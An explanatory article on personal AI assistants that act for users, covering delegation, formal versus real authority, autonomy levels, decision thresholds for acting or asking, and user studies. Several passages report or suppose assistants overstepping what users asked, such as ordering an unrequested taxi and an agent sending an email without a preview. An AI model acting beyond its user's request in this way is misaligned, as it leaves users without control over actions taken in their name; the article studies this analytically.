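# AI assistants that decide on their users' behalf, and how far users can oversee them

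## What does it mean for an AI assistant to decide for its user?

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, the user, including taking actions in the user's accounts and sending messages to other people. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the product and sets its defaults. A third party is anyone else the assistant deals with, such as a restaurant, a shop or a friend. Delegation means handing over a task along with some of the choices inside it, since nobody spells out everything. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, which raises the question of who answers for the result.

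Several such assistants are already on the market. In November, Google's Tasks, the part of its Gemini assistant that acts on a user's behalf, was announced as free in six countries (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026). Tasks can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases, and users can send it jobs by text message or email (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT finds open restaurant tables, books them and joins waitlists (Komando, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*, 2026). Meta launched its assistant Muse in Britain in late November. With the user's permission, Muse can access email and complete bookings and purchases (Faisal, *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, 2026). British restaurants were by then having trouble managing automated requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate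 restaurant booking operations* (2026).

### A dinner booking

Suppose a user types "book dinner for Friday" and the assistant phones a restaurant. The instruction specifies a meal and a day, but not whether the assistant should say that it is an AI, give the user's name, mention the user's nut allergy, accept a table at 7:30 if the restaurant has nothing at 7:00, or then order a taxi that nobody requested. The answers can come from the user's words, preferences the assistant has stored, the developer's training and defaults, the product's settings, or the circumstances at the time, and most come from more than one of these.

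Identity disclosure means telling a third party that it is dealing with an AI and, where relevant, whom the AI acts for. The user in the example typed nothing about disclosure, so the developer's default applies. Google's default is to disclose. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes calls in which the restaurant hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. The user's name comes from their account. The host will probably ask for it, and the product determines whether the user can see that it is being shared. Before the call starts, Gemini shows the number it will dial and the information it is set to share.

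If the assistant has a record of the allergy, it is as a stored preference, perhaps because the user mentioned it months ago while asking about a recipe. Whether the allergy comes up on the phone then depends on how readily the assistant's training leads it to share health information unprompted, and on whether the host asks about dietary needs.

The user's own words matter most in choosing the time of a booking, but they are a poor guide to what the user wants. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that people often cannot say what they want without saying something more specific than they meant. In his example, a diner asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. A user who says "seven" may be happy with anything between half past six and eight, or may have a babysitter who leaves at nine. An assistant that accepts half past seven could therefore depart from the user's words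 and still give the user what they wanted. Google handles this by having the user approve a brief beforehand. The user can specify in it that half past seven will do, or that they would rather have no booking than an outdoor table. If the restaurant asks for something outside the brief, Gemini ends the call and reports back. A request for a deposit always goes back to the user, because the calling system cannot give a card number or pay over the phone.

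An assistant might offer or order a taxi even though nothing in the user's instruction suggests one. This could result from training that rewards helpfulness, combined with a restaurant across town, a forecast of rain, and a setting that permits purchases. Unrequested help is help that the assistant offers or gives without being asked. Ordering the taxi would also be overreach, which is an action beyond what the user asked for.

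Besides setting defaults, the developer influences which requests an assistant carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a person carries out without stopping to think. In current AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions define this zone, and the model complies with any request that triggers no hard violation. So the developer has largely settled in advance whether an assistant told to "book dinner for Friday" will make a phone call or first ask where and for how many.

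### Three readings of "decide"

On the simplest reading, the assistant is a tool and people make all the decisions. The user chose to delegate and approved the brief. The developer wrote the announcement and ruled out card payments. At least one court has viewed an assistant this way. This reading is attractive because it keeps responsibility with someone who can bear it. It is also accurate for the announcement and the deposit, because people settled both before the call.

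It is harder to say who decided when an assistant books a restaurant table for half past seven. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* dates Duplex, the calling system inside Gemini, to 2018. According to GeekRadar, early versions learned one kind of job from calls in the same field, and a model trained for restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another line of business. The current system can work from a written description of the job. The more general that description is, the fewer specific outcomes anyone has chosen in advance. If the user wrote only "somewhere nice, in the evening", no person chose this table at this hour, and the user decided only in the sense of having started the process.

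*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) offers a way to talk about a machine's decisions without claiming to know what goes on inside it. Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance uses its program and assumes that it runs as designed. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for either, so an opponent did better to ask which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals, the rules and the information it had. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and claims only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the system predicts what it does. The same person can switch between stances, treating the machine as a rational opponent during the game and as a physical object when it needs repair.

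Ten years later Dennett went further and held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in volume is a believer in the fullest sense. By his own account, this position had won few converts, and questions about oversight do not depend on it. The same essay includes a test that is more useful here, which is whether describing something as a rational agent predicts anything people did not already know. A lectern fails this test, because describing it as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is predicts nothing new.

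Some explanations of the assistant's behavior on the phone call pass that test, and others fail it. If the announcement is a fixed part of every call, it adds nothing to say that the assistant announces itself because it values honesty. It is useful to say that the assistant will accept half past seven because its goal is a Friday dinner and it has the information that the user is free, since the same description also predicts what it will do if the host offers a quarter to eight or a Saturday. The stance can also mislead. A caller whose only goal was to get the table would pay the deposit, but Gemini does not, and predicting that requires knowing the product's design. Even a good prediction of the choice doesn't establish who should be held responsible for it.

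Several parties may also share the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes the layers of control over what a model recommends when an organisation buys it to help with decisions. The vendor trains the model, the organisation writes prompts and workflows, and the individual user asks questions and applies judgement. The organisation and the user can steer the model only within limits the vendor has set. Park calls this "stacked delegation".

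Park represents the vendor's limit as a cap on how far a model's behaviour can move from its usual pattern, and calculates how far it must move to reverse a recommendation. The required distance rises steeply as the model's usual preference gets stronger. A model that favours an option 99% of the time has to move about three times as far as one that favours it 90% of the time. Park also compares an open model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty, and finds the trained version substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gives it legitimate reason to.

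Booking dinner is very different from the management decisions that Park studied, but the layers look much the same: a developer, a product with settings, and a user. The restaurant is a fourth layer, since it determines which times are available. Unlike the others, this reading explains why a user can word an instruction perfectly and still be unable to change part of the outcome. It is weak at assigning responsibility, because each of the four parties can blame the other three. Park observes that managers remain responsible for decisions even when they did not set the limits.

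For thinking about oversight, it is enough to say that an assistant decides a matter when its output settles it and nobody had settled it beforehand. By that standard, the assistant decides on half past seven if the brief didn't specify a time, but it does not decide on the announcement. This definition leaves open whether anything like belief or experience lies behind the choice.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

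Users nearly always keep the right to overrule an assistant. They can refuse a booking, cancel it, or stop using the assistant, but this right doesn't guarantee that they control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The paper is about firms, where a principal, such as a boss, employs an agent, such as a manager, to look into possible projects and recommend one. The boss can always reverse the recommendation. But a boss who knows little about the projects does best to accept it, because picking another risks a worse result. The manager then has real authority without formal authority.

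The model behind this is short enough to give. Let *E* be the probability that the boss learns what the options are worth, and *e* the probability that the manager does. The boss's best option has value *B* to the boss. If the manager's favourite goes ahead instead, the boss gets *αB* on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the manager's favourite serves the boss. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, a boss who keeps the right to decide can expect

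*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*.

The boss either knows enough to choose the best option or accepts what the manager proposes. A boss who gives the right away can expect

*e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B*,

because an informed manager now picks their own favourite, and the boss's knowledge counts only when the manager has none. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

*E·e·(1 − α)·B*.

This is the value of formal authority when both sides' knowledge stays fixed, and it falls to zero as *E* does. Suppose an assistant knows the options nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9) and its choices give the user 80% of the best possible value (*α* = 0.8). The right to overrule it is worth about 16% of *B* to a user who also knows the options nine times in ten (*E* = 0.9), but less than 2% to a user who knows them one time in ten (*E* = 0.1).

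An assistant that has found a restaurant might ask its user to confirm or cancel a table for two on Friday at 7:30. The user can cancel, but doesn't know which other restaurants had a table at seven or whether the host said anything about nuts, and so confirms. Oversight means watching, checking, stopping or reversing what an automated system does. Information is only one of the conditions for effective oversight, but the others achieve little without it.

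Aghion and Tirole list circumstances that push real authority towards the subordinate, and several apply to a person with a busy phone. One is overload, where a boss with too many decisions has little time to learn about each and approves many poor ones. Another is urgency. They remark that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A user who first hears about the dinner from a summary of the completed call is in a similar position.

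The right to refuse can still give an uninformed person some control. Aghion and Tirole's result depends on the uninformed boss preferring any serious proposal to doing nothing. If some option would do real harm, the boss can withhold consent until the manager provides information that rules that option out. Similarly, a user with a severe allergy can refuse to confirm any restaurant until the assistant reports what the kitchen said.

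The part of the theory about effort applies poorly to AI assistants. In a firm, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects, which is a main reason for bosses to give formal authority away. But there is no obvious reason why software would search less hard because its user keeps changing the booking. The gap that *α* measures also has other causes in AI assistants. A manager may prefer a project for the perks, but Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and attribute the problem to objectives that designers specified badly. A poor guess about the user's taste or a default that suits the developer would also lower *α*.

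Firms also use an arrangement in between, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal reviews the result and can still stop it, though doing so takes effort or money. The principal will then step in only when the loss from leaving the result alone is greater than the effort or expense of stopping it. A user overrides an assistant by replacing its choice with their own, before or after it takes effect, and the same comparison applies. If changing the booking means another call and perhaps a fee, the user will keep a mediocre table and override only a bad one.

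### Five roles for the user

How often the user gets a say depends on the assistant's autonomy, meaning how much it does between one point of user involvement and the next. Engineers have long used scales to rate automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), each named after the role that remains for the user.

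Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. They change only the division of labour from level to level, and keep the model, its tools and its surroundings the same. They argue that the developer decides how much autonomy an assistant has, and that autonomy does not follow automatically from capability, since a very capable assistant has little autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action. The same levels can be applied to the dinner booking.

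| Role of the user | How the work is divided | The dinner booking |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the assistant helps on demand | The user picks the restaurant and the hour and tells the assistant to place the call |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the task; the user can take over at any time | The assistant drafts a shortlist, the user edits it and perhaps makes the call |
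| Consultant | The assistant leads and asks for preferences and feedback | The assistant asks what sort of evening it is, then chooses and books |
| Approver | The assistant turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The assistant settles on a table and asks for a yes or no, or comes back about a deposit |
| Observer | The assistant does everything; the user can read a log and switch it off | The user finds the booking in the log |

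The difference between the consultant and approver levels is easy to miss because both involve the user, but only a consultant helps shape the options. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent at the consultant level asks what the user wants from a report, while one at the approver level has already picked a format and asks only for confirmation. Gemini's restaurant call seems closest to the approver level, though a user who fills in the brief carefully does some of a consultant's work in advance.

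Approvers have two main ways to control what an assistant does. An approval prompt asks them to allow or refuse one action before it happens. A standing rule covers a whole class of actions in advance. It can allow them, forbid them (for instance, "never agree to a deposit") or require the assistant to ask first. Feng and colleagues leave two open problems, which are how an assistant should recognise which actions are consequential enough to bring to the user, and how to keep approval from becoming rubber-stamping. They also compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely alone with one that needs a simple approval from its user to do so, and judge the risks to be similar. This is another example of the gap between formal and real authority, since the approver has a right that the observer lacks but may control no more of what happens.

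The user's role is also a poor guide to how much harm a choice can do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect, and treat reversibility as part of agency. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The user can ring to cancel an ordinary restaurant booking, but can't recover a non-refundable deposit, whether they ordered the payment, approved it or read about it afterwards in the log.

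## When should an assistant act, ask or do nothing?

An assistant that has booked a table across town for a rainy Friday can order a taxi, ask the user whether they want one, or do nothing. Feng and colleagues left open how an assistant should recognise which actions to raise with its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed one answer, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user, given the probability that the user wants the help.

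### LookOut and the threshold for acting

Horvitz tried out the idea in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When the user opens an email, LookOut estimates the probability that they will want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate comes from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort texts. This one was trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability is low, LookOut does nothing, though the user can still click its icon. If it is middling, LookOut asks whether the user wants help. If it is high, LookOut opens the calendar and fills in an appointment, which the user can correct and save. If LookOut can't work out the day, it shows the most likely week, because Horvitz thought it better to do less but get it right than to make a guess that the user has to undo.

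Call the probability *p*. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

*EU(act) = p·u(act, goal) + (1 − p)·u(act, no goal)*

*EU(not act) = p·u(not act, goal) + (1 − p)·u(not act, no goal)*

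Plotted against *p*, both are straight lines. Acting normally starts lower, because unwanted help is a nuisance, and ends higher, because wanted help is useful. The lines cross at the threshold *p\**, where acting and not acting are equally good. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *p* gives

*p\* = [u(not act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / ([u(not act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(not act, goal)])*

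The threshold is the loss from acting when the user didn't want the action, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when the user did want it. The system should act only when *p* is above this threshold.

The threshold is higher when the user is absorbed in other work, because an interruption is worse then, and lower when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if help didn't come.

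### A worked example

Suppose the options for the taxi have these values for the user:

| | The user wants a taxi | The user doesn't want a taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Order one | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Ordering an unwanted taxi loses 0.8 and ordering a wanted one gains 0.6, so *p\** is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. If the assistant can't ask, it should order a taxi when it thinks the probability that the user wants one is above *p\**.

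Asking adds a third line. Horvitz expected a question to be less annoying than an unwanted action, but not as good as getting what one wanted without being asked, and the numbers in the table follow that pattern. Doing nothing is now best below a probability of about 0.29, asking is best from there up to about 0.86, and ordering is best above that. At a probability of 0.6, which was enough to justify ordering when asking wasn't an option, ordering is worth 0.68 and asking is worth 0.86.

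Suppose the fare is prepaid and non-refundable, so that an unwanted taxi has a utility of −5 instead of 0.2. (This is outside Horvitz's zero-to-one scale, but only the differences between utilities affect the thresholds.) The assistant should then order only if the probability that the user wants a taxi is above about 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.29 because it doesn't depend on the utility of ordering, so the assistant should ask across most of the range. LookOut didn't risk a loss like this, because the most it did on its own was fill in a form that the user still had to save.

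### What an answer is worth

The values for asking in the table are assumptions, but an assistant can also calculate them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard idea from decision theory: a question is worth the expected value of the best choice after the answer, minus the value of the best choice now. At a probability of 0.6, the best the assistant can do without asking is 0.68. A correct answer always leads to an outcome worth 1, so it is worth 0.32, and the assistant should ask if the bother to the user costs less than that. (An answer from someone who may be mistaken is worth less.)

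In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model proposes questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and works out how each answer would change its choice. It asks a question only if the expected gain exceeds a fixed penalty per question. The researchers compared this with the common approach of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. A confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so it has to be tuned separately for each task. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

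An assistant can also learn what a user wants by acting, because the user may object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when a question would help, and generally asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

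In the taxi example, the best choice depends heavily on how easily the user can correct a mistake. If cancelling takes one tap, an unwanted taxi might be worth 0.8 instead of 0.2. Asking is then never the best option, and the assistant should order a taxi whenever the probability is above 0.25. Three in four of the taxis it orders near that threshold would be unwanted. That could still work well for a user who sees the notification in time to cancel, but it works badly for one who doesn't. The calculation also leaves out the effect on the driver.

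### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change, and users could also set the two thresholds directly. If users keep the defaults, the assistant relies on the developer's estimate of how annoying an unwanted action is. A developer that earns commission on taxi rides has a reason to set that estimate low. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that start helping without instructions, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn against making acceptance or engagement the objective. Experiments on how people react to unrequested help would be a better basis for the utilities than a designer's guess.

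The formula also requires *p* to be calibrated, meaning that when the assistant estimates 90%, the user wants the help about nine times in ten. Errors in *p* matter most when the stakes are high. Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.99 probability that the user wants the non-refundable taxi, but the true probability is 0.9. The assistant will order the taxi, which has an expected value of 0.4, even though asking first has an expected value of 0.89.

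Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, ran into this problem with a system that estimates two probabilities: that the user needs help, and that they would accept it if offered. Their system offers help when

*p(accept) ≥ C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + p(need)·C(missed help)]*

where *C* is the cost of each mistake. If the need is certain, this has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. With the taxi's costs of 0.8 and 0.6 it gives 0.57, rising to 0.73 if the need is only 50% likely. When they first applied rules of this kind to a model with uncalibrated probabilities, a flat threshold of 0.5 did better. It scored 80.7 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both unwanted offers and missed needs. A threshold that varied with the estimated need scored 70.3, and one computed from the costs alone scored 46.8. The cost-based rule came out ahead only after they had trained the model to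 give better probabilities. So a developer with a poorly calibrated model can make its behaviour worse by adopting the theoretically correct rule.

Calibration is hard to improve from experience because the evidence is one-sided. Tang and colleagues point out that users reject a system's poor suggestions, but when the system stays silent, it gets no feedback on whether help was needed. LookOut partly got around this by recording whether the user opened the calendar by hand soon after reading an email. If so, it counted that email as relevant to scheduling. This method doesn't work when the assistant has no record of what the user did, such as hailing a taxi in the street.

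Even a well-calibrated probability leaves out useful information about the evidence behind it. An assistant might estimate 60% because this user took a taxi on 30 of the last 50 rainy Fridays, or because 60% of other people do. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that these cases call for different behaviour. If the user's habits vary, more questions about their general preference won't help, and the assistant may do better to take an action that is easy to reverse. If it knows little about this user, it should ask. They offer no experiment, and for a single evening Horvitz's formula gives the same answer in both cases. But the argument seems right for an assistant that someone uses for years, since learning a stable preference once improves later decisions.

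The tenth question of the day is probably more irritating than the first, but Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they hold their penalties constant too. In the taxi example, if irritation lowers both values of asking by 0.2, asking is no longer the best option at any probability. With the non-refundable fare, the values would have to fall by about 0.44 for that to happen. So as questions accumulate, an assistant should give up the low-stakes ones first. Tang and colleagues set a budget that limits the total burden of questions and interruptions over time, and An and colleagues suggest letting users set an "asking budget" themselves.

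The user's utilities don't include harm to anyone else. The user may be able to cancel an unwanted booking with a tap, but the restaurant may be left with an empty table. A designer could subtract the restaurant's loss from the value of acting. If an unwanted taxi lowers the driver's utility by 0.5 on the same scale, for example, the threshold between asking and ordering rises from 0.86 to about 0.92. But somebody has to decide how much the driver's loss counts, without the driver's input. An and colleagues propose that assistants shared by a household should represent each affected person's preferences separately from the rule for reconciling them, so that missing information about one person isn't mistaken for agreement. However, the assistant has no profile of a restaurant or a driver.

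Some actions should be excluded before the comparison. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a hard limit, because a large enough expected benefit would outweigh any ordinary penalty. The assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only verified consent can change it, not a strong guess that the user would agree. The assistant may still ask for permission, but without permission to make purchases it can't order the taxi, even at a probability of 0.99. A second limit rules out any action whose chance of causing a severe loss is too high.

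### How current systems choose

Horvitz's basic method compares the options at one moment, but an assistant that stays silent now can still help later. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer emails, based on how long people spent reading them. Tang and colleagues count the chance to learn more and step in later as part of the value of silence. They also distinguish assisting, which means offering a suggestion or draft that the user can reject, from acting, which changes something outside the conversation.

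Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe a system that follows a meeting, lecture or conversation as text and decides when to speak. A language model called IntentFlow gives each new fragment of text one of three labels. "Silent" means waiting for the next fragment. "Fast intervention" means replying at once from the current context, typically in under a second, for instance to explain a term. "Full assistance" means searching the system's long-term memory of the user before composing a reply, a slower process that can still end in silence. The stated objective is the value of help minus *λ* times the burden of interruption, so a higher *λ* makes the system more reluctant to speak.

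PASK's division differs from Horvitz's three options. Quick and full help vary in how much the system looks up, and neither means asking the user for permission. The division mainly saves time and computation, and the system would need a separate check before an action such as a purchase.

Xie and colleagues tested IntentFlow on 100 sessions of transcribed speech with 3,936 turns, about 42% of which called for help. It scored 84.2% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on turns that called for help and on turns that didn't. The best of the other models, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 80.8%. Many of the models did well on only one of the two kinds of turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 93% of the turns that needed no help but only 39% of those that did. Gemini-3-Flash became more intrusive as conversations went on, and its accuracy on turns that needed no help fell from 96% at the start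 to 73% by the last stretch measured. IntentFlow was trained for this task, while the others worked from a prompt, and most of them were small models built for speed. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which is more appropriate when an assistant is explaining a term than when it is spending the user's money.

Using a language model to check every few seconds whether to act is slow and expensive, and may be unnecessary. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small model for this, which represents the user's activity as a network of events linked to files, applications and web pages. It decides when to call a language model and which of those items to pass on, and the language model then writes the suggestion. The small model took 11 milliseconds per event, compared with 40 to 3,927 for the language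 models they tried in the same role. It also ranked an event that required help above one that didn't about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model. The language models they tried were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so a leading model might still judge the timing better.

The small model raised the F1 scores of all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues paired it with, by an average of 16.7 points. Better timing accounts for only a little of this gain. The average score fell by 3.2 points when they called the language model at every event and kept everything else the same, and by 8.6 when they kept the timing but replaced the selected files and pages with random ones. At its standard setting, the small model called the language model on roughly four events in five, although only about a quarter required it, and an automated judge rejected between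 a third and a half of the resulting suggestions. The small model's probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average, and by 23 after a standard correction. Errors of that size may be tolerable for suggestions a user can ignore, but they are far too large for a purchase that is only worth making when the probability is above 98%.

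## Which decisions do people want to hand over, and when do they welcome unrequested help?

In the taxi example, the values of acting, asking and doing nothing were assumptions. Surveys and experiments give some evidence of what people want from an assistant, although many participants were imagining an assistant or had only just started using one.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering nine areas of life. In it, 289 US adults who had used AI before each judged one randomly chosen scenario per area, from a set of 45. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were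 "none". People also disagreed within areas. For personal finance, 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and 19% were "none".

Trust was the best predictor of the wish to delegate. With the other measured factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 more points on the delegation scale. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points), expected to save money (0.07 per point), or wanted the AI to take the lead (0.20 per point), though wanting the AI to take the lead is nearly the same as wanting to delegate. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concerns made no measurable difference, but people who worry about their data may also trust the assistant less, in which case holding trust constant would hide the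 effect of those concerns. Because the survey measured everything at once, it can't show that raising trust would make people delegate more.

### Doing the work and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some help how the AI should go about the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described an AI that assists or works alongside the user, 48% described one that carries out the task itself, and 26% described both. One person wanted the AI to find and coordinate times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that execution (how much of the work the AI does) is separate from authority (whether the user still approves, reviews or can override what matters), so someone can hand over all of the work and still keep full authority.

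The distinction is sound, but the survey is weak evidence for how many people care about it. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final decision for the user, but the question didn't mention approval, so people who left it out may have taken it for granted.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, run commands and send messages, for five student tasks. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how much they wanted the agent to ask for approval before acting.

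| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as the risky part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, so sending it was not strictly overreach, but the student still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without a further check.

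They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, but not because of high stakes alone. Their evidence is that the last task had the highest stakes but drew the least demand for approval. But in that task OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student would have submitted it. The comparison shows more clearly that people want an assistant to ask before it acts, and care less about being asked when it only advises. The email also had the lowest success rating, and every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email's quality or the task order may explain part of the drop in trust.

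The two studies' findings are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Wheeler and colleagues found that communication was the area in which the largest share of people, 25%, wanted to hand over the entire task, while an email was what the students in the other study most wanted to approve. The same person could want the assistant to write the whole message and still want to press "send".

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of drivers, reported in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*. They asked 126 people, nearly all in Germany, how much autonomy a car's assistant should have for 14 functions, on a scale from 0 to 4. At 0 the user does the task alone, at 1 the system suggests, at 2 it acts once the user approves, at 3 it acts unless the user vetoes, and at 4 it acts on its own. Weather updates averaged 2.77 and ambient lighting 2.48. People wanted the assistant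 to have less autonomy in sending a text message (1.15) or starting a phone call (1.25) than in overtaking the vehicle ahead (1.48). They gave less autonomy to functions they thought could embarrass them, endanger them or expose private information.

Respondents chose approval about twice as often as veto, 534 times against 258. At least for cars, many people would rather approve an action beforehand than have to stop it in time. This matters for the act-or-ask threshold, because an assistant that calculates that an unwanted taxi is easy to cancel will order one without asking.

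### When help arrives unasked

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested unrequested help on 65 students who were writing code. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which replied only to messages, and 20 minutes with one of three versions of an assistant that also offered suggestions. Two versions normally made an offer only when the student had paused for five seconds and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last offer. Among students who tried the basic version, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant, as did 80% of those whose version could also preview its changes in their code. The third version shortened the minimum gap between offers from 20 seconds to five and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three. Only 47% of the students who tried it preferred it to the ordinary assistant, and students called it distracting and annoying.

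Students nevertheless passed between 12% and 18% more test cases with the three versions than with the ordinary assistant. Even the frequent version helped, although most students didn't want it. The ordinary assistant couldn't see the student's code, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Chen and colleagues also changed several features of the frequent version at once, including the guidance in its prompts, so the shorter wait may not be the only reason students disliked it.

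*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, an assistant for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default, PEARL commented every time the player connected two elements on the board, with no minimum gap between comments. Four of the ten players complained about the interruptions, and at least five minimised or abandoned the assistant. One said that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Several of those who complained liked the same explanations when they had asked for them. Others found the advice generic, so timing wasn't the only problem. Two players also felt that unrequested help spoils the fun, which fits the survey finding that people delegate less when they value doing the activity themselves.

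By contrast, learners who were stuck on calculus and received unrequested help rated it as supportive, and about a third wanted it more often. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a randomised study of 117 adults. One group had a tutor that watched their handwriting through a phone camera and could step in unasked. The other two groups had tutors that only answered messages, one with a view of the paper and one without. The proactive tutor checked the page at regular intervals but decided each time whether a message was worth sending, and its unrequested messages often pointed out errors. PEARL commented on correct and unfinished moves alike. That difference could explain the reactions, although a game and a calculus lesson also differ in other ways.

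The most favourable figures come from ProAgent, an assistant for smart glasses that uses the wearer's surroundings to offer help such as bus times and price comparisons. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 20 people record 92 hours of daily life with wearable cameras and phones, then rate the help the system generated for those situations. 85% were satisfied, and 75% said the help wasn't intrusive, with the rest neutral. Because participants rated the help afterwards, rather than having a bus reminder appear in the middle of a conversation, the results are better evidence of whether the help was relevant than of how much interruption people will put up with.

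Participants' comments complicate the earlier comparison of acting with asking. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help, which many saw as an unnecessary interruption. Asking before ordering a taxi protects users from paying for a ride they don't want, but showing a bus time carries no such risk, and asking first takes about as much of their attention as the bus time itself.

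### Good work taken too far

An assistant can also pick a useful task and do it well, but go further than the user wanted. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, call this a problem of intervention depth and distinguish three levels. The assistant can prepare material without presenting it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. For a trip, that might mean collecting flight options, proposing one, or buying the ticket.

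Proactivity-Gym is a set of ten simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days each, with three simulated users per scenario who want the assistant to go further on some tasks than on others. Across 23 combinations of language models and the software that connects a model to its tools, scores for finding and doing useful work correlated only weakly with scores for going as far as the user wanted (*r* = 0.34). Differences in the first account for about 12% of the differences in the second, so a developer who picks the most capable model can't assume that it will also go only as far as users want.

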